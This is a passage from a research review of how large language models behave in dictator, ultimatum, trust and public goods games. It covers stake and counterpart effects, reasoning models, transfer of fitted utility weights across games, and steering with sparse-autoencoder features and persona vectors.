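The rent version suggests that disguising the game can prompt other remembered answers. In this version, a landlord can offer a tenant a discount but will receive the full rent if the tenant refuses. Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the plain game, recommended a discount of about 13 percent. OLMo 2 and the three Phi 4 models recommended between 16 and 26 percent. Removing a learned habit of fairness would not by itself explain Gemma 3's increase from zero. The models may have suggested whatever seemed normal for the setting, which would be half for a pot of money, a modest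 cut for rent and little or nothing for currency.

Changing one feature at a time makes the cause easier to find. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers changed the payoffs and removed a hint about the equilibrium. Renaming the options Circle and Square led to noisy, mixed play in all four models tested. The labels clearly mattered, but "Cooperate" is also a word of approval, so the renaming removed that approval as well as a clue to which game was being played.

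*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more general test, covering the dictator game and six other tasks. The researchers fit a behavioural model to choices made under some descriptions of a game, then compare how well it predicts choices under a new description with the performance of a model fitted directly to those choices. OLMo 2's published parameters would do badly on such a test, because they imply an average gift of about 55 percent, while OLMo 2 offered 15 percent in the first-person currency version.

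The opposite approach keeps the familiar wording and changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this for the ultimatum game by paying the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder trying to maximize its points should then reject an offer of 37, while one relying on the remembered answer may accept it.

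A similar change would suit the dictator game. If the other player received three dollars for each dollar given, a dictator who wanted equal payoffs would give a quarter of the pot, while a model that was repeating the familiar even split would still give half. The change would also vary the price of giving, and Cook and colleagues would need that variation to estimate guilt separately from noise.

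## Offers by newer models as stakes and counterparts change

In all four utility formulas, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies the utility of every split by 1,000, so the chooser's preferred share stays the same. The formulas also have no term for who the other player is. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that many chat models change their offers a great deal depending on the size of the pot and who the counterpart is.

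### Six models and two kinds of player

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. As proposer, the model either played for itself or advised a user, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They started with 100 repetitions of each combination, then reduced this to 50 because the answers varied so little.

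The table shows the average offer as a percentage of the pot. The figures in the last column are published, and the others are calculated from the published regressions.

| Model | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | Advising, to an AI | Advising, to a person | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28 | 20 | 43 | 3 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 30 | 50 | 10 | 48 | 33.1 |
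| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 73 | 3 | 18 | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 67 | 62 | 63 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 83 | 75 | 63 | 67.9 |

People offer slightly more than 40 percent on average. Human subjects in these experiments play for themselves against other people, so the second column is the best one to compare with their offers, and the models there range from 18 to 83 percent. Llama 3.3 70B is closest to the human average in the last column, at 44 percent, but none of its four averages is close to 44. It gave another AI almost everything when it played for itself and almost nothing when it advised a user.

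The effect of the stakes also depended on the players. When DeepSeek-R1 played for itself against another AI, its fitted offer fell from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. A model that offered half of the two smaller pots and a tenth of the two larger ones would produce the same fitted line. Its offers to a person stayed at about half. As the stakes rose, Gemma's offers to another AI fell from 50 to 5 percent when it played for itself, but rose from about zero to 86 percent when it advised a user. Only GPT-5 mini's offers were unrelated to the stakes overall.

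Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that people reject offers below 25 percent and that another AI rejects offers below the proposing model's own average threshold. Llama 3.3 70B, playing for itself against an AI, gave up 96 percent by offering too much. GPT-5 mini, advising a user against an AI, gave up the same share, apparently by offering slightly too little. Its average offer and average threshold in that setting were both below 1 percent, so an offer just under the threshold counted as losing the whole pot. GPT-5 mini's figure is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against a real responder.

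### Which preferences lead to offers above half

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, every unit offered beyond an equal split lowers the proposer's utility, whatever the values of α (envy) and β (guilt). Fear of rejection can explain such offers only if the proposer has strange beliefs, since a Fehr-Schmidt responder always accepts an equal split. A proposer with no envy who offers $9 of $10 must think that an offer of $5 has less than a one-in-five chance of being accepted, even if the $9 offer is certain to be accepted, and no belief can justify offering the whole pot.

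The Charness-Rabin formula allows such offers because σ, the weight on the other player's payoff when behind, can be positive. If the pot is 1 and the proposer offers a share p above one half, the utility is:

U = (1 − σ)(1 − p) + σp = (1 − σ) + (2σ − 1)p

Utility rises with the offer if σ is above one half. Giving everything away must also give more utility than keeping everything, which requires σ + ρ to be above 1, where ρ is the weight when ahead. This holds whenever both weights are above one half. For comparison, the strong altruists in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment had a σ of 0.16 to 0.19.

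The formula is linear, so a proposer with a σ above one half should give everything away. Explaining average offers of 62 percent from Mistral and 68 percent from Llama 3.2 therefore requires either noise or a curved utility function. With a CES curvature r of zero, the self-weight a equals the share kept, so these averages would imply self-weights of 0.38 and 0.32. Llama 3.3's offers imply a σ above one half when it plays for itself against an AI, but a strong preference for the proposer's own payoff when it acts as an adviser, so no single pair of weights fits both.

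### Altruism or misread instructions

Araujo and Uhlig call these large offers an "altruistic mode" and suspect that training models to be helpful has made them too polite. They didn't compare the models with versions from before that training, so this is a guess. The models may also have misread the instructions.

A model could easily misread the answer format. The prompt gives the model $10 "to distribute" between itself and the other player, and the model must then fill in two amounts, labelled "keep" and "distribute", that add up to $10. A model that took "distribute" to mean dividing the whole sum between both players would enter $10 under "distribute" and zero under "keep", and the researchers would record an offer of 100 percent. This misreading could explain Llama 3.3's offers to another AI, although Llama 3.3 offered very little under the adviser prompt, which uses the same word.

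The models' explanations are mixed evidence. Mistral, advising a user playing against an AI, recommended keeping $1 and giving $9, so it had not confused the labels in that case. It argued that this would make a payoff above zero more likely, but offering $5 would also have done that and cost the user much less. In other explanations, models called the game "zero-sum", although a rejection costs both players money. Some described a generous split as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own.

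Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the generous offers are features of the models, not errors. They also warn that a stated reason doesn't show how a model arrived at its offer, and they describe no test of whether the models understood the payoffs. Ross and colleagues ran such a test, and their version of Mistral 7B failed it. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, confusion seems at least as likely an explanation for the generous offers as altruism.

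Llama 3.3 70B is larger, but it also plays oddly in other games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. In the cooperation games, Llama 3.3 cooperated 14 percent of the time after the other player cooperated and 22 percent after the other player defected. Altruism could explain ignoring what the other player did, but not cooperating more often after a defection.

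### Ten models as dictators and proposers

Polachek and colleagues compared ten models' dictator gifts with their ultimatum offers. They adapted an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in Northeast India and published in 2011, in which the pots ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest pot was then worth about $410, or 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a pot of 200,000 rupees and collected up to 300 answers per model, game and pot.

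The next table shows average shares, in percent, for the four pots that the human subjects also faced. The dictator averages are calculated from the results for each pot.

| Model | Tested | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 31 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 24 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | Feb to May 2025 | 46 | 34 |
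| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Feb to May 2025 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | Feb to May 2025 | 49 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 4 | 20 |
| Kimi K1.5 | Feb 2025 | 37 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Feb 2025 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| People (2011) | – | – | 19 |

Two of the model names may be wrong, because the identifiers in the appendix are for GPT-5 rather than GPT-5.1 and for Claude Opus 4.5 rather than 4.1.

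The human average of 19 percent is far below the usual 40 because the original instructions included an argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The models received the same argument, so 19 percent is the right comparison for their ultimatum offers. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 still offered about twice as much as people did.

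Five models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. Preferences can't easily explain this, since the risk of rejection can only be a reason to offer more. Polachek and colleagues attribute it to a failure of strategic reasoning. The instructions may also have contributed, because the ultimatum version contains a longer argument for a minimal offer than the dictator version does. That longer argument may have led GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 to offer less.

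The averages also hide large changes between pots. These are the figures for the four newest models, in percent:

| Game and chooser | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, GPT-5.1 | 45.7 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| Dictator, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 13.1 | 16.8 |
| Dictator, Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Dictator, Opus 4.1 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
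| Ultimatum, GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Ultimatum, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| Ultimatum, Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Ultimatum, Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Ultimatum, people | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – |

People offered a steadily smaller share as the pot grew, though only 24 people made offers at 20,000 rupees. Andersen and colleagues also found that responders were less likely to reject low offers when the stakes were higher, so self-interested proposers could safely offer less. That reason doesn't apply to dictators, whose recipients can't reject an offer, and it can't explain why GPT-5.1 gave 13 percent of 2,000 rupees but 47 percent of 200,000.

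Across 1,200 answers, Sonnet 4.5 always offered exactly half of three of the pots and exactly a fifth of another. At 20,000 rupees, its average and standard error are consistent with an even mix of those two shares. It seems to switch between a few round shares, so a smooth function of the stakes would describe its offers poorly.

The prompt's wording also had large effects. The prompt began by telling the model to respond as if human, and repeating this at the end raised the average ultimatum offer by 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Opus, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Telling the models that they already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of GPT-4 and Kimi by about 15 points, while human subjects' earlier earnings had no significant effect on their offers.

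### Whether reasoning models give less

DeepSeek-R1, the most selfish dictator of the ten, is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. A fairer test of reasoning's effect compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same developer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) did this with four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025, running each game 100 times.

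| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | Dictator gift | Cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, same with thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% |

In every pair, the reasoning model gave less and was closer to the average human dictator, who gives about 28 percent. The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, but prompting a single model to reason had a similar effect. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models contributed less than other models in public goods games where players could choose to join a group that punishes free-riders.

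The size of the effect depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 percent in Li and Shirado's dictator game but almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version, where it was told in the instructions that the smallest gift would earn it the most. A model that reasons more may also respond more strongly to such a hint.

Reasoning didn't consistently reduce cooperation in Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40 percent of the time without extended thinking and 39 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 29 to 27 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, at 37 percent compared with 31. In a repeated game, cooperating now can earn cooperation later, so careful reasoning may lead even a selfish player to cooperate. The evidence that reasoning lowers giving is much stronger for single decisions than for repeated games.

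### Models released in 2026

Dictator shares do not seem to have been published for individual models released in 2026. Affonso's set of games includes the dictator game, but the paper reports fairness results only for ultimatum offers, and mostly by developer. Anthropic's models, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, offered 40 to 50 percent of the pot. OpenAI's newest models, up to GPT-5.4, offered less. The Anthropic offers are higher than those Polachek and colleagues recorded for Sonnet 4.5 and for the model they call Opus 4.1. Affonso's prompts contain no argument for low offers, which probably accounts for much of that difference.

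Affonso reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than reasoning ability does, which counts against treating chat models as a single type. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But cheaper models like GPT-5 Nano played one another as well as scripted strategies, while the most advanced models, like Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted strategies, once per combination.

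Most models respond strongly to what the other player does, so their cooperation rates depend partly on their opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 69 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5 percent after its opponent defected. Its opponents had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.6's opponents. With the same mix as Opus, Haiku would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time in those rounds instead of 37 percent. A model partly shapes this mix itself, because opponents that copy its last move cooperate more when it does, but part of the apparent difference in character between the models could come from their opponents.

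*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found an equally strong response in Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. On average, they cooperated 91 percent of the time with a generous counterpart and 18 percent with an extortionate one. These reasoning models also understood the task better than the study's non-reasoning models, so their choices are less likely to result from misreading it.

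Changing only the description of the counterpart can change how much a model offers. In *Social Priors* (2026), models with $10 chose how much to send to another player. After ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, models with antisocial training sent $7.30 to someone described as a person but $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. Models with prosocial training sent about $8.60 to either. Both groups expected about $15 back from the AI user, so different expectations don't explain why the antisocial group sent that user less than half as much as the prosocial group did.

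Larger stakes don't always change models' decisions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models received a score for how similar the other player was to them, then played a prisoner's dilemma. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 changed their decisions little. Raising only the benefit to the other player led several models to cooperate at lower similarity scores, as a player who gives some weight to the other's payoff would be expected to do.

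### Fitting parameters across stakes and counterparts

Noise alone can make giving change with the stakes, so such a change doesn't prove that preferences have changed. In the random-utility model, a dictator who gives in whole dollars, with a payoff weight b of 0.6 and a precision γ fixed at 1 per dollar, gives away on average 31 percent of $10, 4.5 percent of $100 and about 0.5 percent of $1,000. The percentage falls because giving away any given share costs more when the pot is larger, so the dictator does it by mistake less often.

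That explanation works only if gifts from small pots vary widely. But Sonnet 4.5 gave the same amount every time at 20 rupees, and Araujo and Uhlig found little variation within most of their settings. Noise of this kind also can't explain why GPT-5.1's gifts rose again at the highest stakes.

The fitted self-weight a changes with the size of the pot. If the CES curvature r is zero, GPT-5.1's dictator gifts imply an a of 0.54 at 20 rupees, 0.87 at 2,000 and 0.53 at 200,000. The first and last values would make the model almost perfectly even-handed, while the middle one would make it more selfish than the average person in Chen and colleagues' sample. Pooling all five pots gives 0.66, which predicts a gift of 34 percent of every pot, more than 20 percentage points too high at 2,000 rupees.

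Studies that use one pot and one kind of counterpart can't detect this problem, since their estimates may look precise only because the model repeats itself. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) addresses part of it by running several neutral rewordings of each dictator prompt. A study could vary the pot and the counterpart as well, then run a prediction test like the one in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. For Llama 3.3 70B, a weight fitted to its offers to another AI would badly mispredict its advice to a user facing the same AI.

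## Whether weights fitted in one game predict choices in another

Using weights fitted in one game to predict choices in another is a stricter test than predicting choices in the same game, and it helps show whether the weights describe a model's behavior more generally. People's fitted weights predict their choices in new games with mixed success, so a chat model's weights don't have to predict perfectly for the model to resemble a person.

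### One utility function for tests and games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts fitted the same utility function to choices in 15 preference tests and three social dilemmas (games in which a player's best choice may be bad for the group). They used Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, three open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each.

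Besides the payoffs x and y, each choice can have an environmental outcome E, such as money for an environmental cause or a change in a shared resource. The formula is:

U = m·[(1 − t)·x + t·y] − q·|x − y| + e·E

The weight on money is m, and t is the share of that weight placed on the other player's payoff. The weight q penalises a gap between the payoffs, whoever is ahead, and a negative q means the chooser likes gaps. The weight on the environment is e. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1.

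The altruism share t equals 1 − b in the payoff-weight formula. Without the environment, the whole formula becomes Charness and Rabin's, with ρ = t + q/m and σ = t − q/m. The strong altruists among the Zurich students had a ρ of 0.46 and a σ of 0.16, so their t was 0.31 and their q/m was 0.15.

Of the 15 tests, ten are established and the researchers designed the other five for this study. Six measure social preferences and nine measure environmental preferences. The social tests include the 39 dictator choices that the Zurich students faced and a set of 50 budgets like those in the American studies.

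The dilemmas lasted one to five rounds. Both players received 10 tokens per round, and the model was given the rule its scripted partner followed.

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together. If it returns 0.75 to each, contributing costs the player 0.25 and gives the partner 0.75. In a single round, a player who cares only about money then contributes everything if t is above 0.25 and nothing if it is below.
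- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. If there is a 50 percent chance of losing half, even a selfish player will pay up to 2.5 tokens to reach the threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, players put effort into harvesting a shared resource, which can collapse, and each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises. In one version, effort stops paying at a total of 18. If the partner puts in 5 in the last round, a selfish player puts in 6 or 7, and a player who counts both payoffs equally puts in 4.

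A low contribution can come from selfishness or from ignoring later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five other parameters together with the weights: the precision of choices, the discount on future rounds, the chance of looking only one round ahead, the tendency to repeat the last action, and the rate of random lapses. For each game they drew 500 scenarios with different payoffs, partners and numbers of rounds. The tests have no later rounds, so they required only two of the five parameters, precision and the lapse rate.

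### Generous in the tests, selfish in the dilemmas

Without a persona, all three models had an altruism share of about one half in the tests and close to zero in every dilemma. In the public goods example above, the test weights predict that a model will contribute all 10 tokens, and the dilemma weights predict none. The environmental weight was also high in the tests and much lower in the dilemmas. The inequality weight was near zero in both.

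The single set of weights fitted to all the Zurich students gives an altruism share of 0.17. Compared with that share, the same models look more altruistic than the students in the tests and less altruistic in the dilemmas.

Poor planning could make a model look selfish in a game with several rounds, so Abels and colleagues also looked at the final round, when there is nothing left to plan, and compared the models' choices with predictions based only on the parameters from the tests. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three dilemmas. The gap was especially clear for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the parameters predicted a fairly balanced division but the models left their partners with little.

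It is harder to say why the models changed. Abels and colleagues suggest that isolated one-shot choices may reveal different preferences from those that guide a model when several goals conflict. The change of partner may also matter. The tests have a passive recipient, while the dilemmas have a partner who always contributes the same amount or copies the model's last move. Such a partner may look more like a program than a person, and many models change their offers when the counterpart is an AI. Each dilemma also had only one wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the incentives from the effect of the wording.

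### Weights under 24 personas

Abels and colleagues then gave the models 24 personas, each describing in words how much to care about one's own money, other people's money, the payoff gap and the environment. Some put all the weight on one concern, and others divided it equally between two or three. One persona cared about none of them, so it had no target for comparison, which left 23. The table compares the instructed weights with the average estimates. The figure for the environment persona in the dilemmas is the mean of the three published averages.

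| Instructed weight | Estimate from dilemmas | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism share t = 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| Altruism share t = 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Inequality q = −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| Inequality q = 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Money m = 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| Money m = 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Environment e = 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |
| Environment e = 1 | 0.762 | 0.945 |

The correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the tests. These correlations are high partly because many of the instructions were extreme, and the models were much worse at following intermediate ones. In the dilemmas, personas with an instructed money weight of one third had an average estimated weight of 0.471, and those with an instructed weight of one half averaged 0.484.

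The persona that cared only about the environment had a fitted weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. Taking less from the common pool can protect both the resource and the player's own earnings, which may make concern for the environment hard to distinguish from self-interest.

Instructions can easily outweigh a model's default behavior. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that, in trust games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, selfish and unselfish personas changed choices more than switching models or types of game did.

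### Carrying a fitted model into another game

Abels and colleagues used all the parameters fitted in one dilemma, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a benchmark player that had the persona's instructed weights and planned almost perfectly. Three models and six pairs of source and target games gave 18 comparisons.

| Measure of prediction | Transferred parameters against the benchmark |
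|---|---|
| Most likely action matches the actual one | As good or better in 15 of 18 comparisons |
| Probability given to the actual choices | Better in every comparison |
| Closeness of the predicted range of actions | Better in every comparison |
| Match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Better except from common-pool to public goods |
| Resulting payoffs and environmental outcomes | Mixed; always better from collective-risk, always worse from common-pool to public goods |

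The second row is the least impressive, because the benchmark almost always gives one action a probability near 1. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which is 1.2 for a probability of 30 percent and 9.2 for one in ten thousand. As the researchers acknowledge, such a benchmark will therefore lose to almost any forecast that allows for noise. The first row is a fairer comparison, since it counts only whether the action rated most likely was the one chosen.

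Even that row doesn't isolate the weights, because the habits of planning and repetition were also carried over to the new game and could account for some of the success. A useful comparison would combine the instructed weights with the planning and error parameters from the source game. Abels and colleagues ran a similar comparison within each game, fixing the weights at the instructed values and refitting everything else. Their full model still predicted better, so the departures from the instructions were at least partly systematic.

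The transfer scores also average over the 23 personas. A model told to care only about other people will probably help its partner in any dilemma, so predicting that correctly is weak evidence of how well the weights predict its choices without such an instruction. The evidence without a persona is more limited, though all three models were consistent in having an altruism share near zero in all three dilemmas.

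With personas, altruism estimates from the tests corresponded strongly with those from the dilemmas for Gemma and Qwen, about as strongly as estimates from another dilemma did. The tests did worse for the money and environmental weights. Weights fitted in the collective-risk dilemma gave the best predictions for both of the other games, perhaps because contributing in it is costly, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool dilemma.

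### Failures in other games and other wordings

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, an overlapping team (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) ran a second test of whether preferences carry over, using eight models that included GPT-5.4. They first measured each model's social value orientation, an angle calculated from six choices between splits. An angle of zero means caring only about one's own payoff, and 45 degrees means caring equally about both players' payoffs.

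The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. Whoever ends it gets three quarters of a pot that grows with each pass. At the first turn, stopping gives the player 30 and the other 10. If the player passes and the other stops immediately, the player gets 20 and the other 60. A player with a payoff weight b below 5/6 would pass even when expecting the other to stop immediately, so altruism should affect play.

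Saponara and colleagues found no relation between the models' angles and their play, but eight models are too few to rule out a modest relation, and three of them mostly failed a comprehension test. The angles were also unstable. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own, and reversing the order of the options changed the result for several models.

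The models acted on a preference profile when the prompt included one. With profiles taken from human participants, more prosocial profiles generally led to more passing, and the error in matching human play fell on average by 25 percent in one version of the game and 36 percent in the other. A model can evidently work out what an altruist would do in a new game even if its own default choices don't follow the preferences it showed in a test.

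A fitted relation can also fail when only the wording changes. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* tested this with 40 descriptions of each game, comparing predictions fitted to other descriptions with predictions fitted to the target description. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average discrepancy was 0.525 for both the dictator and trust games, 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.464 for the public goods game, but 0.052 for choices between lotteries.

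These numbers are worst-case limits on how far a score could change. Many small shifts can produce a large discrepancy, so the numbers do not mean that half of the predictions in the dictator game were wrong. But the sharp contrast with lotteries suggests that descriptions matter most where they can bring to mind a norm of fairness or cooperation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the discrepancy averaged over all the games, but raised it slightly in the dictator game and by about a fifth in the ultimatum game.

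Fitted preferences can also fail to predict behavior outside money games. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94 percent of seven models' held-out choices between outcomes. But when they promised the models an outcome for good writing, judges chose the text written for a preferred outcome over one written for a less preferred outcome only 51 percent of the time.

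### Features for generous and selfish answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for a common cause of giving inside Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the model's internal activity under the two persona prompts, which are identical except that one uses the word "generous" and the other "selfish". The difference in activity is only a starting point, because each activity pattern mixes many signals.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. Features are usually easier to interpret than the original activity, and researchers can strengthen or weaken them while the model runs.

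Zhang and colleagues scored each feature by how closely its direction matched the difference between the generous and selfish prompts. They repeated this with eight other prompt pairs that changed the sum of money, the verb or the adjectives. They kept only features that ranked highly and pointed the same way in all nine pairs, then selected the top 2,048, or 0.024 percent of the total.

They sorted these features by the tasks that activated them. One group of 328 was relatively more active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning, and another group of 327 was relatively more active in tasks such as recognising sentiment or stereotypes. The remaining 1,393 fitted neither group.

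To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces selected activity under one prompt with the activity recorded under another. Patching the reasoning-related features from the selfish prompt into the generous one lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the other group lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. Average gifts under the two prompts differ by 27 points, so the reasoning-related features account for just over a third of the gap when patched in this direction.

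Zhang and colleagues classed a feature as related to fairness if it promoted words such as "half", "equal" or "50", and to self-interest if it promoted words such as "zero" or "minimal". The model had to answer with a single number, so some of these features may make particular numbers more likely rather than representing fairness or self-interest.

### Steering from one game to the next

Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 classified features into a steering vector and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved dictator gifts toward an even split, and subtracting it moved them toward zero. The Federal Reserve study also shifted dictator giving with steering vectors, but Zhang and colleagues tested theirs in other games too.

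As investor in the trust game, Llama sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with the vector added, and 2.8 percent with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a public good, gifts in dictator games with other prices, and ultimatum offers, and subtracting it lowered them.

The altruism vector also raised the smallest ultimatum offer that Llama would accept. This is odd, because an altruistic responder has less reason to destroy the proposer's money by rejecting an offer. A vector that pulls answers toward an equal split would explain the larger offers, the higher demands, and why strong steering in the dictator game moved gifts toward half.

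As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But the correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, so the puzzles are a poor test of whether the vector pulls answers toward 50. A better test would be dividing $100 between a safe and a risky asset. Zhang and colleagues did steer the model in that task, and in one about choosing between money now and money later, but they only plot the results as curves and don't discuss them.

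Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, avoid part of this problem. They built an altruism vector for another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, from its responses to 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers, not from a money game. Adding the vector raised the model's average dictator gift from $15 to $55 out of $100, and a shift toward half can't easily explain an average above half. The vector also raised ultimatum offers and the compensation the model paid to a player it had harmed.

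Subtracting Sun and Zhang's vector worked less well. Weak doses made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger doses raised its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one internal direction. They also found that a vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but made its choices in some games less forgiving. This is a good reason to measure transfer by choices instead of explanations.

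### Shared directions and different weights

Llama's choices without steering show how the steering results and the failed predictions can both occur. It gave away 46.4 percent as dictator but sent 16.4 percent in the trust game, even though giving costs less there because each dollar sent becomes three for the other player.

A CES chooser who gives 46.4 percent in the dictator game at equal prices would also send 46.4 percent in the trust game if the curvature r is zero, even when expecting nothing back. With a positive r, the chooser would send more. With a very negative r, the chooser wants to keep the payoffs in balance and would still send about 22 percent. Expecting some money back would raise these amounts. The dictator gift therefore cannot predict an investment as low as 16.4 percent, whatever the value of r. However, one vector changed giving in both games in the same direction.

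The vector shows which way an internal change pushes the model's choices. A fitted weight has to describe the model's choices without that change, and these can differ from game to game even if the model reuses some of the same features. For example, wording that suggests sharing might activate those features strongly, while wording that suggests investment might activate them weakly.

Abels and colleagues' design can show whether weights fitted to a model's choices in one game predict its choices in a new one, which is what someone deploying the model needs to know. The design can't show whether the same internal process produced the choices in both games. Zhang and colleagues' interventions give causal evidence that some features affect choices across games. But even if adding a vector raises giving in every game, that doesn't predict how much the model will give without steering.

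The causal evidence is also narrower. It comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used next-token probabilities to measure how much it gave, without letting it reason first. Sun and Zhang's model is no larger. Reasoning models often give less in one-shot games, and researchers would have to repeat the interventions on them to learn whether their giving depends on similar features.

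## Whether chat models form one narrow prosocial type

Many of these experiments suggest that chat models all behave like one kind of person, who is generous and gives nearly the same answer every time. Testing this requires comparing the same kind of variation, because variation across runs of one model, variation across models and variation across people are different quantities.

### Three kinds of spread

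Within-model variation is the spread across repeated runs of one model, between-model variation is the spread across different models, and between-person variation is the spread across different people. A study that runs one model 100 times and asks 100 people once each compares within-model variation with between-person variation, so the model will look narrow even if it behaves exactly like an ordinary person.

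Suppose people's usual gifts out of $100 have a standard deviation of $20, and each person, if asked again with no memory of earlier answers, would vary around their own usual gift with a standard deviation of $5. Asking 100 people once each would give a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or about $20.60, while asking one of them 100 times would give about $5. A model that copied this person perfectly would also have a standard deviation of about $5, so it would seem to vary only a quarter as much as people do. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that people's self-weights were spread more than ten times as widely as GPT-3.5's.

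A fairer test averages each model's gifts over its runs and compares the spread of those averages with the spread between people. This takes many models, because if ten unrelated models each behaved like a randomly chosen person from the example, the standard deviation of their averages could easily fall between about $11 and $29 by chance. Real models are also related, since several often come from one developer and companies train them on much of the same text.

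### Temperature as noise

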